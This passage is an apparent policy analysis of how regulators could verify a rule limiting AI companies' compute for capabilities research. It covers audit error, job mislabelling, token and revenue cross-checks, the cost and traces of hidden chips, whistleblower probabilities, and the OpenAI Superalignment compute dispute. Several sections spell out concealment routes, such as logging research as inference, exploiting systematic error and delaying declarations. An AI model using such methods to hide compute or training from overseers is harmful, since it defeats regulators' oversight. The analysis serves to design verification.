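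These errors also complicate the principle that unexplained chips count toward the capabilities ceiling. A standard error of 2% is 20,000 chips, two fifths of the 5% allowance. An honest company that used its full allowance would appear to exceed the ceiling about half the time because of measurement error alone. The regulator would have to disregard small remainders, or companies would have to stay some way below the ceiling.

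### Repeating the account, and the nuclear precedent

Auditors can detect smaller diversions by repeating the account. If each monthly account has a standard error of 2% and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average over twelve months has a standard error of about 0.6%. A steady 1% diversion is then 1.7 standard errors from zero. After two years it is 2.4, which is enough to justify an investigation, but by then the company has had two years of extra research.

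Averaging only reduces random error. If the conversion table rates one type of chip 2% too low, every monthly account contains the same mistake, and so does the average. Suppose that 1 percentage point of the 2% standard error is systematic in this way. The standard error of the average would then never fall below 1%, however many months it covered, and a 1% diversion would never stand out. A company could also exploit this kind of error, because staff who know that the account is off by a fixed amount can divert that amount every month.

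Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem for decades. In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, defines "material unaccounted for" as the difference between the nuclear material a site should have according to its books and the material that it measures there:

material unaccounted for = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

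The discrepancy should be zero at a site that handles sealed, countable items, and any other result calls for an investigation. At a site that processes powders or liquids, the IAEA expects some discrepancy and checks whether it exceeds two or three standard errors. The agency also adds up discrepancies over several periods, which can reveal a small but steady loss. To reduce systematic error, measurement staff calibrate their instruments on samples with known contents. Auditors of compute could do something similar by running test jobs of known length and checking how the company's logs record them.

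Chips are like the sealed items, because an auditor can count them and expect to find every one, while chip-hours are more like the powders. Based on operating experience from the 1970s, the IAEA lists the expected uncertainty in a plant's material balance as 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for scrap storage and 25% for waste storage. The 2% assumed for compute is larger than the figure for any of the listed processing plants, but smaller than the figure for scrap storage. Computer logs might allow a smaller error, but only if the auditors can trust them.

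The comparison also shows why a percentage can be misleading. At a plant that handled 5,000 kilograms of plutonium, an uncertainty of 1% would be 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. The IAEA therefore supplements the balance with seals and surveillance to keep track of material between measurements. Auditors of compute need such additional evidence even more, because nobody can measure a chip-hour after it has passed, whereas inspectors can weigh plutonium again. If the company didn't record the chip-hour properly at the time, the auditors have to reconstruct it from other traces.

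### Compute under the wrong label

The account can balance even when the company mislabels how it uses its chips, which is a more serious weakness than measurement error. Suppose the example company uses 50,000 of its inference chips for capabilities experiments but continues to log them as external inference. It reports 70/25/5 when the true split is 65/25/10, and the remainder is still zero. A zero remainder rules out large unrecorded uses of the listed chips, but it can't show that the company used them as recorded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore has auditors add up declared uses that have also been verified, partly by rerunning some of the work.

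Auditors can expose some mislabelling if they stop accepting the company's chip-hours and calculate how many the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues propose a formula for this, designed for checks between states:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Auditors would assume a high utilisation, as if the company had worked efficiently. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, needs 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 13.9 million at 20%. If a company reports 13.9 million but auditors believe that 40% was achievable, they count only 6.9 million towards the run. The other 7 million go into the unexplained remainder, and the company has to account for them.

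A company could respond by exaggerating how much computing it did. Baker and colleagues worry that it might claim to have run the same job several times, submit code containing calculations it never performed, or report inference whose answers it could predict with less compute than running the model would take. They suggest looking for duplicate jobs, inspecting the code, and requiring that auditors be able to reproduce a model's intermediate results as well as its answers. They expect the calculations that were never performed to be the hardest to detect.

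Assuming high efficiency also means an honest company with mediocre software can't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues would use the best utilisation achievable in practice rather than a theoretical maximum, and might give companies technical help to reach it. That seems reasonable for training, where they report about 50% is already common. It would be harder to agree on a figure for thousands of small experiments, which differ far more from one another.

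The formula doesn't help when the company did the work and lied only about its purpose. A capabilities experiment logged as safety research uses exactly as many chip-hours as the company reports. To find it, someone has to inspect individual jobs, for example by sampling them.

### Checking inference against tokens and revenue

External inference leaves evidence outside the company, because customers receive answers and many pay for them. Companies usually bill by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. An auditor can therefore ask whether the tokens billed would have kept the claimed number of chips busy.

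The calculation is the one Baker and colleagues use for declared work. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a number set during training) for each token. Suppose the example company's model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and its chips run at 20% utilisation. Each chip then processes about 3.6 million tokens an hour. If the company processed 20 quadrillion tokens for customers in a year, it needed 5.56 billion chip-hours, or about 634,000 chips running all year. It claims to have used 700,000, which leaves about 66,000 chips unaccounted for, more than its entire allowance for capabilities R&D.

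The company could reply that its utilisation was 18% rather than 20%. At 18%, the same tokens require about 705,000 chips and the gap disappears. A company could therefore hide more than the entire capabilities budget by misstating utilisation by 2 percentage points, and true utilisation could easily vary by that much. Chips run more efficiently when reading a customer's question than when writing the answer, and less efficiently when customers want quick replies. When a company reuses work it has already done on a long document, it may bill for tokens that took almost no computation to process. A real company also runs several models of different sizes, so the auditor needs a separate calculation for each.

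Auditors could narrow the range by timing the company's own serving software on a few of its machines, with instruments attached to the hardware if necessary. The company would want the software to look slow, since a low speed makes its claimed chip-hours more plausible, but it would then have to hide the faster version from its engineers or from the auditors. Auditors could also track tokens per chip-hour each month. If the figure suddenly fell by a tenth without a new model or a change in demand, the company would have to explain the drop.

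Revenue is a rougher guide, but it's harder to fake, because customers' payments pass through banks and appear in audited accounts. A company that reported a large increase in external inference without much new income would have to show who received the output. There could be many innocent explanations, though, since free users bring in nothing, subscribers pay the same however much they use the service, and prices change. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 come to almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on serving paying customers, but that ratio would be a poor benchmark under a 70% floor, because lower prices would reduce the revenue from each chip-hour at an honest company too.

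Suppose auditors combined all this evidence to estimate the chips needed for external inference, with a standard error of 10%, or 70,000 chips. If the company claimed 700,000 chips but had only enough business for 500,000, the gap would be almost three standard errors. If it had instead secretly moved 50,000 chips to capabilities R&D, doubling its research, the gap would be only 0.7 standard errors.

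## Why a few percent is hard to hide, and how much it would buy

When the compute account can't reveal 50,000 diverted chips, auditors have other evidence. Somebody had to buy or rent those chips, connect them to power and give them work worth the risk. People who doubt that a large developer could hide even a few percent of its compute rely on this evidence. They assume that a few percent of a very large fleet is a lot of equipment, that so much equipment leaves traces, and that any amount small enough to hide would be too small to matter. The last assumption is the weakest, particularly when the rule permits very little research.

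### Chips, megawatts and money

In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large developers tend to pay less because they sign for years at a time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses survey prices from August 2025 equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent on a three-year contract. Prices have risen since. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps developers find chips to rent, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The example company would probably pay between $1.30 and $2.74 an hour.

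The power needed for a given amount of compute depends on the age of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and networking equipment. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it needs about 830 watts per H100-equivalent.

| Concealed share | Chips | Server power | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8–1.5 MW | $11–24 million |
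| 1% | 10,000 | 8–15 MW | $114–240 million |
| 5% | 50,000 | 41–73 MW | $570 million–$1.2 billion |

Cooling and other building systems would add to the power, and Epoch AI allows for an extra 10% to 70%. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, so a company that hid 5% would have three times as many chips as Meta used. A tenth of a percent would be easier to hide, because a company that spends more than $10 billion a year on compute could hide $20 million among its ordinary bills.

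### What undeclared chips leave behind

The traces depend on whether the company hides the chips themselves or only the work they do.

| Trace | Undeclared chips | Mislabelled chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases and cloud contracts | A sale or rental that matches nothing on the company's list | Nothing unusual |
| Electricity | An unlisted site, or a listed one that draws too much | Little or no change in the total |
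| Financing and audited accounts | Loans, leases or payments for chips missing from the list | The right total, possibly under the wrong heading |
| Job records | None in the systems the auditors know about | Jobs whose code, data or timing doesn't fit the label |
| The resulting model or findings | Progress that the declared research doesn't explain | The same |

Undeclared chips leave records at other companies, and the developer can't alter those records. Renting 50,000 chips quietly would also be difficult. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Large developers get their chips through four- or five-year contracts for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, and the cloud provider often uses such a contract to borrow the money for the equipment. Sometimes a bigger cloud company signs the contract and passes the compute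 on to the developer. To hide 5%, the example company would need a contract only slightly smaller than these, so the provider, its lenders and perhaps an intermediary would all have it on file.

Buying the chips would involve lenders too, unless the company had the cash. Elon Musk said in October that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to look for chip rentals by organisations that might be doing forbidden research.

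These records are useful only if someone compares them with the company's declaration. To a lender, the loan and the contract behind it look ordinary, so it has no reason to ask whether the chips are on a regulator's list. The provider may not know who is using the chips. SemiAnalysis had heard of customers subletting parts of the clusters they rented, and a developer could get its extra chips through another firm in a similar way. Auditors therefore need the suppliers' records as well as the company's, and they need to know who uses the chips each customer rents.

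Outsiders without those records could not find a concealed 5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public information on more than 500 large systems and estimated that these made up only 10–20% of all existing AI supercomputer capacity. Estimates are rough even for OpenAI, which has disclosed how much power its data centres use. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, based on those disclosures, is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while reported spending gives 1.64 million. Epoch AI considers these virtually identical, but the gap of 100,000 chips is more than 5% of the fleet. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI also appears to round its power figures to the nearest 100 megawatts, which could hide up to 50 megawatts, roughly what 50,000 chips need.

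Suppliers' public accounts sometimes narrow the range. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, reported that two customers provided 45% and 20% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and that no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI believes Meta was neither of the two, and concluded that Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year. But a secret customer could also stay below 10%. At $1.30 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost less than $800 million a year, so CoreWeave could supply them all without the customer standing out in its accounts.

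An auditor who can read the contracts and electricity bills doesn't have to estimate the total this way. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two properties that help: compute is measurable, and only a small number of companies have enough of it for this work. Because there are few developers and few large suppliers, auditors could plausibly check every big contract. Undeclared compute on the scale of several percent therefore does seem hard to hide within one country, if auditors have that kind of access.

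### Why a false label is easier

A company that mislabels its chips doesn't need to buy, finance or power anything extra. Auditors have already counted its equipment and its total bills are correct, so most of the evidence that would expose undeclared compute is missing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the related point that, under agreements between states, a figure for the split between training and inference gives little information on its own about whether anyone is developing AI covertly.

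Monthly electricity totals are of limited help to auditors. Training a model and serving customers both use a lot of power, so the total changes little when a company moves chips from one to the other. Minute-by-minute readings could be more informative, because customer demand rises and falls through the day while a training run can continue at full speed all night. But heavy power use at night wouldn't prove that a company was hiding training, because it may have honest reasons to run other jobs then.

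The audited accounts are more useful, at least for a company that sells shares to the public. Anthropic's share prospectus separates the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. Suppose a company reported 50,000 research chips to the regulator as external inference. If it entered their cost as research, its accounts would contradict its report to the regulator. If it entered their cost as serving customers, it would also be misleading investors, and its main business would look less profitable by $570 million or more a year. The financial auditors may not notice either way, because they don't check individual jobs. But somebody in the finance department would have to maintain the false figure every quarter.

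Mislabelling also costs the company the revenue that the diverted chips would have earned. This would be a strong deterrent in a market where customers want more compute than they can get. A 70% floor weakens this deterrent, because the company has to serve more customers than it would choose to, and the last chips it adds bring in the least money. It would lose little revenue by diverting those chips.

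Job records are the best remaining evidence, but they reveal some kinds of work more clearly than others. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, reads an enormous dataset and saves copies of an unfinished model. An auditor who looked at the records would be unlikely to mistake it for serving customers. Small experiments are much harder to recognise. Thousands of them can run on a few chips each and finish within hours, and many use the same code as legitimate tests of safety or serving speed. Most R&D compute spending already goes to work other than final training runs, so a company could hide the larger part of its research without ever doing one.

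The researchers' own notes can also contradict the false label. Scher points out that research is difficult and that researchers benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. A team that can't look up what it tried last month will waste compute repeating itself. A company can restrict access to such notes, but it can hardly do without them, and everyone who reads them learns what the chips were used for.

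### What the company has to do with the result

A company has to use its hidden research to benefit from it. If the company releases a better model, outsiders can test it and ask whether the declared research could have produced it. Scher lists unexplained capability gains among the signs inspectors could look for.

Such gains would rarely be conclusive, because honest developers already differ greatly in what they get from the same compute. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched on some tests, is ten times as much. If honest companies can differ this much, an auditor can't infer from a good model that another company has secretly doubled its research. The test would work better inside one company, where auditors could compare each new model with its predecessor and with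 the experiments that led to it.

The company could instead keep the model internal and use it for research. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as the US certifies aircraft, lists unsanctioned deployment first among its enforcement problems, with internal use as the example. Customers would not see the model, but the company would need more compute to run it, and more of its staff would come into contact with it.

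The least visible product of a secret experiment is an idea. The experiment might show that a certain change in the training method works, and the company could then adopt the change in its permitted research without saying how it knew. The finding may fit in a few lines of code. Scher reports Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Eight chips are 0.0008% of the example company's fleet. Auditors will never find them by accounting for compute, and an allocation rule wouldn't prevent that research anyway, since it would fit easily within the 5%.

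However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models. Scher cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most consequential innovations vary with scale, so testing them takes a lot of compute. A company would need thousands of chips to do this kind of research in secret. The difficulty of hiding compute therefore matters more for testing ideas than for coming up with them.

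### When a small share is a large gain

Five percent of a fleet sounds like a minor breach. But a cheating company would compare the hidden chips with the chips it may legally use for the same work:

capabilities compute, relative to obeying the rule = (permitted share + concealed share) ÷ permitted share

| Permitted for capabilities R&D | Concealed | Capabilities compute | Pace of research, if it grows with the square root of compute |
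| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 1.2 times | 1.10 times |
| 5% | 5% | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| 15% | 5% | 1.33 times | 1.15 times |
| 30% | 1% | 1.03 times | 1.02 times |
| 30% | 5% | 1.17 times | 1.08 times |

The same 50,000 chips double the research of a company that may use 5% but add only a sixth to the research of a company that may use 30%. A stricter rule therefore gives a company more to gain from each hidden chip and requires more accurate checks. Suppose a regulator will tolerate cheating that adds no more than a tenth to permitted research. Its auditors then have to notice 30,000 hidden chips under a 30% ceiling and 5,000 under a 5% ceiling. The compute account is far too imprecise to detect 5,000.

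Hidden compute adds proportionally less when a company also benefits from research that the rule allows under another heading. If we include the AI Futures Project's allowance for leakage from safety research, an honest company already has the equivalent of 10%, so a hidden 5% would increase its total by half rather than double it.

A small group will get less from each chip if it can't ask colleagues for help, or if it works on an undeclared site without the company's usual software. If the hidden chips were half as productive as the declared ones, 50,000 of them would bring the company's total research to 1.5 times the permitted amount instead of twice. Mislabelled chips would probably lose less productivity, since they remain in the main data centres.

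### How much faster research would go

Doubling compute wouldn't double the pace of research, because a company tries its most promising experiments first and its researchers can only think of so many good ones. The square root in the table is one simple way to represent this. Doubling compute would make research only 1.19 times as fast if pace grew with the fourth root of compute instead, and twice as fast if compute were the only thing holding researchers back. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far compute limits frontier research, and that earlier studies disagree.

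According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress calculated from past trends that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it adds a little over three months.

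Under the square-root assumption, a company that cheated by using twice the permitted compute would complete 17 months of research in a year, measured at the pace of a rival that obeyed the rule. Its lead would grow from five months after one year to ten months after two. The Institute for Progress estimate instead implies a lead that stays at about three months for as long as the ratio of compute stays the same. Those three months are measured at the pace of recent years, so if the rule made everyone's progress three times slower, the honest rival would need nearly ten months to make the same progress. Both approaches suggest that doubling research compute for a year or two would gain a company several months, which could be decisive in a close race.

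The Institute for Progress figure compares whole companies, including the chips that serve customers, so it doesn't clearly apply to research chips alone. A cheat would also lose some of its lead. The same analysis estimates that Chinese developers recover about half of their 13-month disadvantage by training on American models' outputs. If a cheat released its new model, honest rivals could presumably learn from it too.

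Cheating would do much less to undo the overall slowdown. Before the rule, the example company used about 660,000 chips for research of all kinds. Under the square-root assumption, cutting that to 50,000 would make its research 3.6 times slower, and with another 50,000 hidden chips it would still be 2.6 times slower than before the rule. Even if every developer cheated on this scale, most of the slowdown would remain. A hidden 5% is dangerous mainly because it rewards the dishonest company, and because honest companies may start cheating too once they suspect it.

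These calculations may understate the gain, because they assume that researchers are people, whose number doesn't change when the company gets more chips. If AI systems do the research, extra chips also mean extra researchers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That forecast depends on large improvements in efficiency and may well prove wrong. But if something like it came true, a company that hid 5% of its compute could run a very large research staff in secret.

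### A training run inside the hidden share

Instead of spreading the chips over many experiments, the company could use them to train one model. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the 16-bit format that developers have commonly used for training. With 50,000 chips running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

50,000 × 7.8 million × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

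California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold in their laws on frontier AI models, and the hidden run would pass it after 58 days. The run would use between three and fifteen times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. At the prices above, it would cost between $140 million and $300 million. The company could double the run's total compute by training in an 8-bit format, if it kept the same utilisation.

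A concealed 1% would be much less useful for this purpose. In 90 days, 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within the estimated range for training GPT-4o. They would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A single job would be hard to keep secret for that long, and rivals would have advanced by the time it finished.

The run appears smaller over a longer accounting period. It takes 5% of the company's compute over 90 days but only about 1.2% over a full year, which is well within the account's error. An annual report could easily miss a frontier training run that a quarterly report would have some chance of catching.

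A final run of 108 million chip-hours depends on earlier research, which would normally use several times as much compute. The example company could do much of that research legally, because its 50,000 permitted chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year. It would then only have to hide the final run, but that is the easiest part to recognise in the job records. A company that feared an inspection might prefer to train the model openly within its allowance and hide the experiments.

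### Growing fleets and better methods

All of these figures are for a fleet that stays the same size, but real fleets grow. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At that rate, compute doubles every six months. A company that secretly doubled its research compute would therefore have the amount that an honest rival of the same size expects to have six months later.

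Fast growth gives a company more opportunities to hide new chips. A fleet that quadruples in a year grows by about 5% every two weeks. If the example company put each new rack to work on arrival but declared it two weeks late, it would always have about 5% more compute than it reported. Auditors couldn't rule out a real two-week installation delay. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new equipment, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. To detect the late declarations, someone would have to compare delivery records with the power drawn by each new hall, or visit the hall.

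The number of chips the rule permits also grows with the company's fleet. If the example company's fleet quadrupled each year, its 5% allowance would rise from 50,000 chips to 200,000 after one year and 800,000 after two. It could then legally use more chips for capabilities R&D than the 660,000 it had used for all its research before the rule. A company that can wait two years has less reason to cheat, but by then the rule would also allow far more research than it did at first. Epoch AI doubts that growth this fast can last, because the largest developers already have a substantial share of the world's AI compute and production is growing more slowly than their fleets. After two years at that rate, the example company would have 16 million H100-equivalents, about as many as were running worldwide at the end of 2025.

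Better methods, such as distillation, reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Epoch AI found weak evidence that distillation can make training several times more efficient across a broad range of tasks, and a developer could distil its own best model without anyone's permission. Suppose all such improvements together cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. The hidden run that took 50,000 chips this year would take about 17,000 next year and 5,600 the year after. If the fleet also quadrupled each year, the run's share of it would fall from 5% to 0.4% and then to 0.03%.

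By that time the model would no longer be at the frontier, so the company would gain little over its rivals by training it in secret. But if the government adopted the rule because models above a certain level are dangerous, those models would be just as dangerous after better ones appeared. A percentage ceiling can limit how far a cheating company gets ahead of its competitors. But to keep anyone from secretly building a model of a given capability, the regulator would have to detect secret use of a smaller share of the fleet every year.

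## What employees can see and how often they report

A breach too small to show up in the compute account may still be obvious to the people carrying it out. Somebody has to assign the diverted chips, design the experiments and decide what to tell the regulator. The AI Futures Project suggests that whistleblowers might be enough, given harsh penalties, but this depends on those people reporting the breach.

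The penalties have to be harsh because nobody can count on employees to report a breach. A company that sees a one in three chance of exposure might still obey, but only if the penalty is more than three times what it could gain by cheating. The group didn't estimate the chance of exposure, which depends on how many employees know about the breach and how likely each of them is to report it.

### Who would know about a breach

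Baker and colleagues list who would know about different kinds of violation. If a company hid a whole data centre, the witnesses would include builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in the purchasing and legal departments. If it used declared chips for undeclared work, the witnesses would mostly be the researchers, the managers who ordered the work and the staff who run the cluster. Mislabelling work therefore leaves fewer witnesses and fewer records than hiding a data centre.

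Under a compute-allocation rule, these people would see different parts of a breach.

| Staff | What they see | What they could show a regulator | What they may not know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who schedule jobs on the cluster | Each job's owner, label and number of chips | Research jobs with an inference label | What an unfamiliar experiment is for |
| Research leads | Their team's budget, requests and results | Their team used more chips than the company declared | How much other teams use |
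| Individual researchers | The code and purpose of their own experiments | An experiment was capabilities work | Which heading the company reported it under |
| Finance staff | Contracts, invoices and cost headings | Payments for unlisted chips, or two sets of figures | What any chip was running |
| Data-centre staff | Deliveries, racks and power use | An undeclared hall or site | What any chip was running |

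Researchers have the best view of the work, but the rule allows some capabilities research. At the example company, someone who runs experiments on 1,000 chips can't tell whether those chips belong to the permitted 50,000 or to a secret 50,000. During a complete pause, the same person would know at once that the experiments broke the rule.

A company can also limit what its employees learn. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator might involve only a small group of carefully vetted and closely watched people. AI developers have good reasons to keep their best methods from most of their staff, so a new restriction might not look suspicious. A company that mislabels its chips doesn't need to isolate its researchers, as long as it keeps the company-wide totals from them. For example, two hundred people could work on the hidden chips while only five knew that the company was hiding them.

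The remedy, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is to let employees confidentially see what the company has declared about their own work. Each research lead at the example company could then see how many chips the company had reported for their team. If the company had logged 50,000 research chips as external inference, the research teams' declared totals would be about half of what they really used. Many leads would notice that their own figure was wrong without knowing anything about other teams. The regulator would have to supply these figures from the company's official declaration, because otherwise the company could give its staff different figures.

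### A simple model of leaks

Suppose that *n* people know about a breach and that each has the same chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, whatever the others do. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance that somebody reports within a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the model gives the following results. The 90-day column covers the hidden training run described earlier.

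| People who know | Within 90 days | Within a year | Within three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 95% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% | 26% |

The claim that large breaches are hard to keep secret depends on the top row. Public lists of contributors suggest that building a frontier model takes hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. But most of these people might not know that a project broke an allocation rule, and *n* includes only those who do.

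The model also assumes that people decide independently, which colleagues rarely do. If each insider has a 4% chance of reporting at half of all companies, and management has frightened everyone into silence at the other half, the average chance is still 2%. But the probability that at least one of 200 insiders reports falls from 98% to 50%, because at half of the companies nobody reports, however many people know. With five insiders, it falls only from 10% to 9%. Shared loyalty or fear therefore lowers the chance of a report most in large groups, where the model puts it highest.

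The value of *p* also varies between people and over time. A company would choose the people it trusted most, and anyone who has kept quiet for a year is probably less likely than average to speak in the next, so the three-year figures are too high. But people may become more willing to talk once they leave the company. Taking part can also make someone either more or less likely to report. An engineer who has already falsified a label may fear prosecution, while one who has just been ordered to falsify one has a strong reason to report the order first.

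A regulator can make reports more likely by ensuring that employees understand the rule and know where to report violations. Scher suggests training researchers in both, and having leaders say publicly that orders from a superior are no excuse for breaking the rule. He cites James Schlesinger, who as director of the CIA in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

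### How realistic is 2%?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate *p* from three real secrets that insiders had exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. For each secret, he used the number of people who could have known and the number of years before exposure to calculate the *p* that would give a 50% chance of exposure by then.

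Grimes's lowest figure, which assumes 30,000 people over about six years in the PRISM case, is roughly 0.0004% per person per year. His highest, which assumes 500 people over a similar period in the FBI case, is about 0.025%. The assumed 2% is 80 times that. At Grimes's highest figure, 200 insiders would have only about a 5% chance of producing a report within a year, and 50 insiders about 1%.

Critics object to his choice of cases and numbers. All three secrets came out, so he had no examples of secrets that lasted, which makes his estimates too high. But he counted the NSA's whole workforce as potential leakers, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM, which makes his estimate too low. If only 300 had known, *p* would be about 0.04%, and the chance that at least one of 200 insiders would report within a year would still be just 8%.

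AI researchers may be much more willing to talk than intelligence officers, who face prison for leaking. Many employees of frontier companies signed the letter on pacing AI development, so a secret project might well include people who support the rule. But a company could avoid recruiting anyone who signed publicly. A figure of 2% is possible if reporting is safe and employees care about the rule, but Grimes's cases aren't evidence for it.

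### What corporate fraud suggests

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17%, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each revealed 13%, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, 7%.

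Employees revealed frauds despite the risk to their jobs. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged having lost the job, quit under pressure or had to accept very different duties. The share of frauds that employees revealed was much higher in healthcare, where the law often offered them a reward.

These figures include only discovered frauds. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same economists estimated how many stay hidden by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. The clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had started earlier. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, the extra discoveries indicate how much normal scrutiny misses. The economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The true share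 may be lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

Together, the two studies imply that employees expose roughly 6% of all frauds at large companies (17% of one third). The calculation is crude, since the samples differ and many frauds involve only a few people, but it gives little reason to expect employees to expose most compute breaches if the government merely waits for them to come forward.

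The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reports a higher figure for tips, which uncovered 43% of the 1,921 cases it collected from members around the world for *Occupational Fraud 2024*. Just over half of those tips came from employees. External audits uncovered only 3% of the cases, although most of the organisations had them. But these cases mostly involve people who stole from their employer, and the employer usually wants to hear about that. If a company itself decides to break a compute-allocation rule, an employee has to report it to someone outside, and may have to accuse the managers who set their pay.

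The typical fraud in that survey lasted a year before anyone detected it. In that time, a company that doubled its research compute could gain several months on a rival that obeyed the limit, and it would keep what it had learned even if someone later reported the breach.

### How Volkswagen kept its secret

Some concealments last far longer, even when many people know about them. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. It sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide, including in the US from the 2009 model year. In 2014, researchers led by West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road, and the two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American regulators then questioned the company for more than a year. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed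 supervisors and told Californian officials about the software. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception weeks later.

German newspapers reported that a technician had warned internally about illegal practices in 2011, without effect. Nobody is publicly known to have told the regulators before the road tests. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US in 2017, it admitted that about 40 employees had deleted documents as the scandal approached. If 40 people had known throughout the seven years, and each had a 2% chance per year of reporting it, the leak model gives a 99.7% chance that at least one of them would have done so.

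Volkswagen isn't a typical case, because it is famous partly for how long its secret lasted. But it shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly when colleagues share responsibility for what they are hiding. It also resembles a compute breach in that the software was a small technical change inside a large legitimate product. Outside measurements exposed Volkswagen, but they are harder to make when the violation is a false label inside a company's own data centre.

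### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The closest precedent for a compute-allocation rule is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Leike publicly called the commitment "not a small amount" and the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

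Both leaders announced their departures in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's broader research efforts (Goldman, 2024). A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people familiar with the team agreed it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

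According to the sources, OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than it had promised. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage worsened after Sutskever joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Another said it had existed from the start.

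Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn, and OpenAI did not comment on the allegations. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly replied to Leike, thanking him and saying the company needed to keep improving its safety work. According to Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI also defended the reorganisation as a way to bring the safety researchers into its wider research arm.

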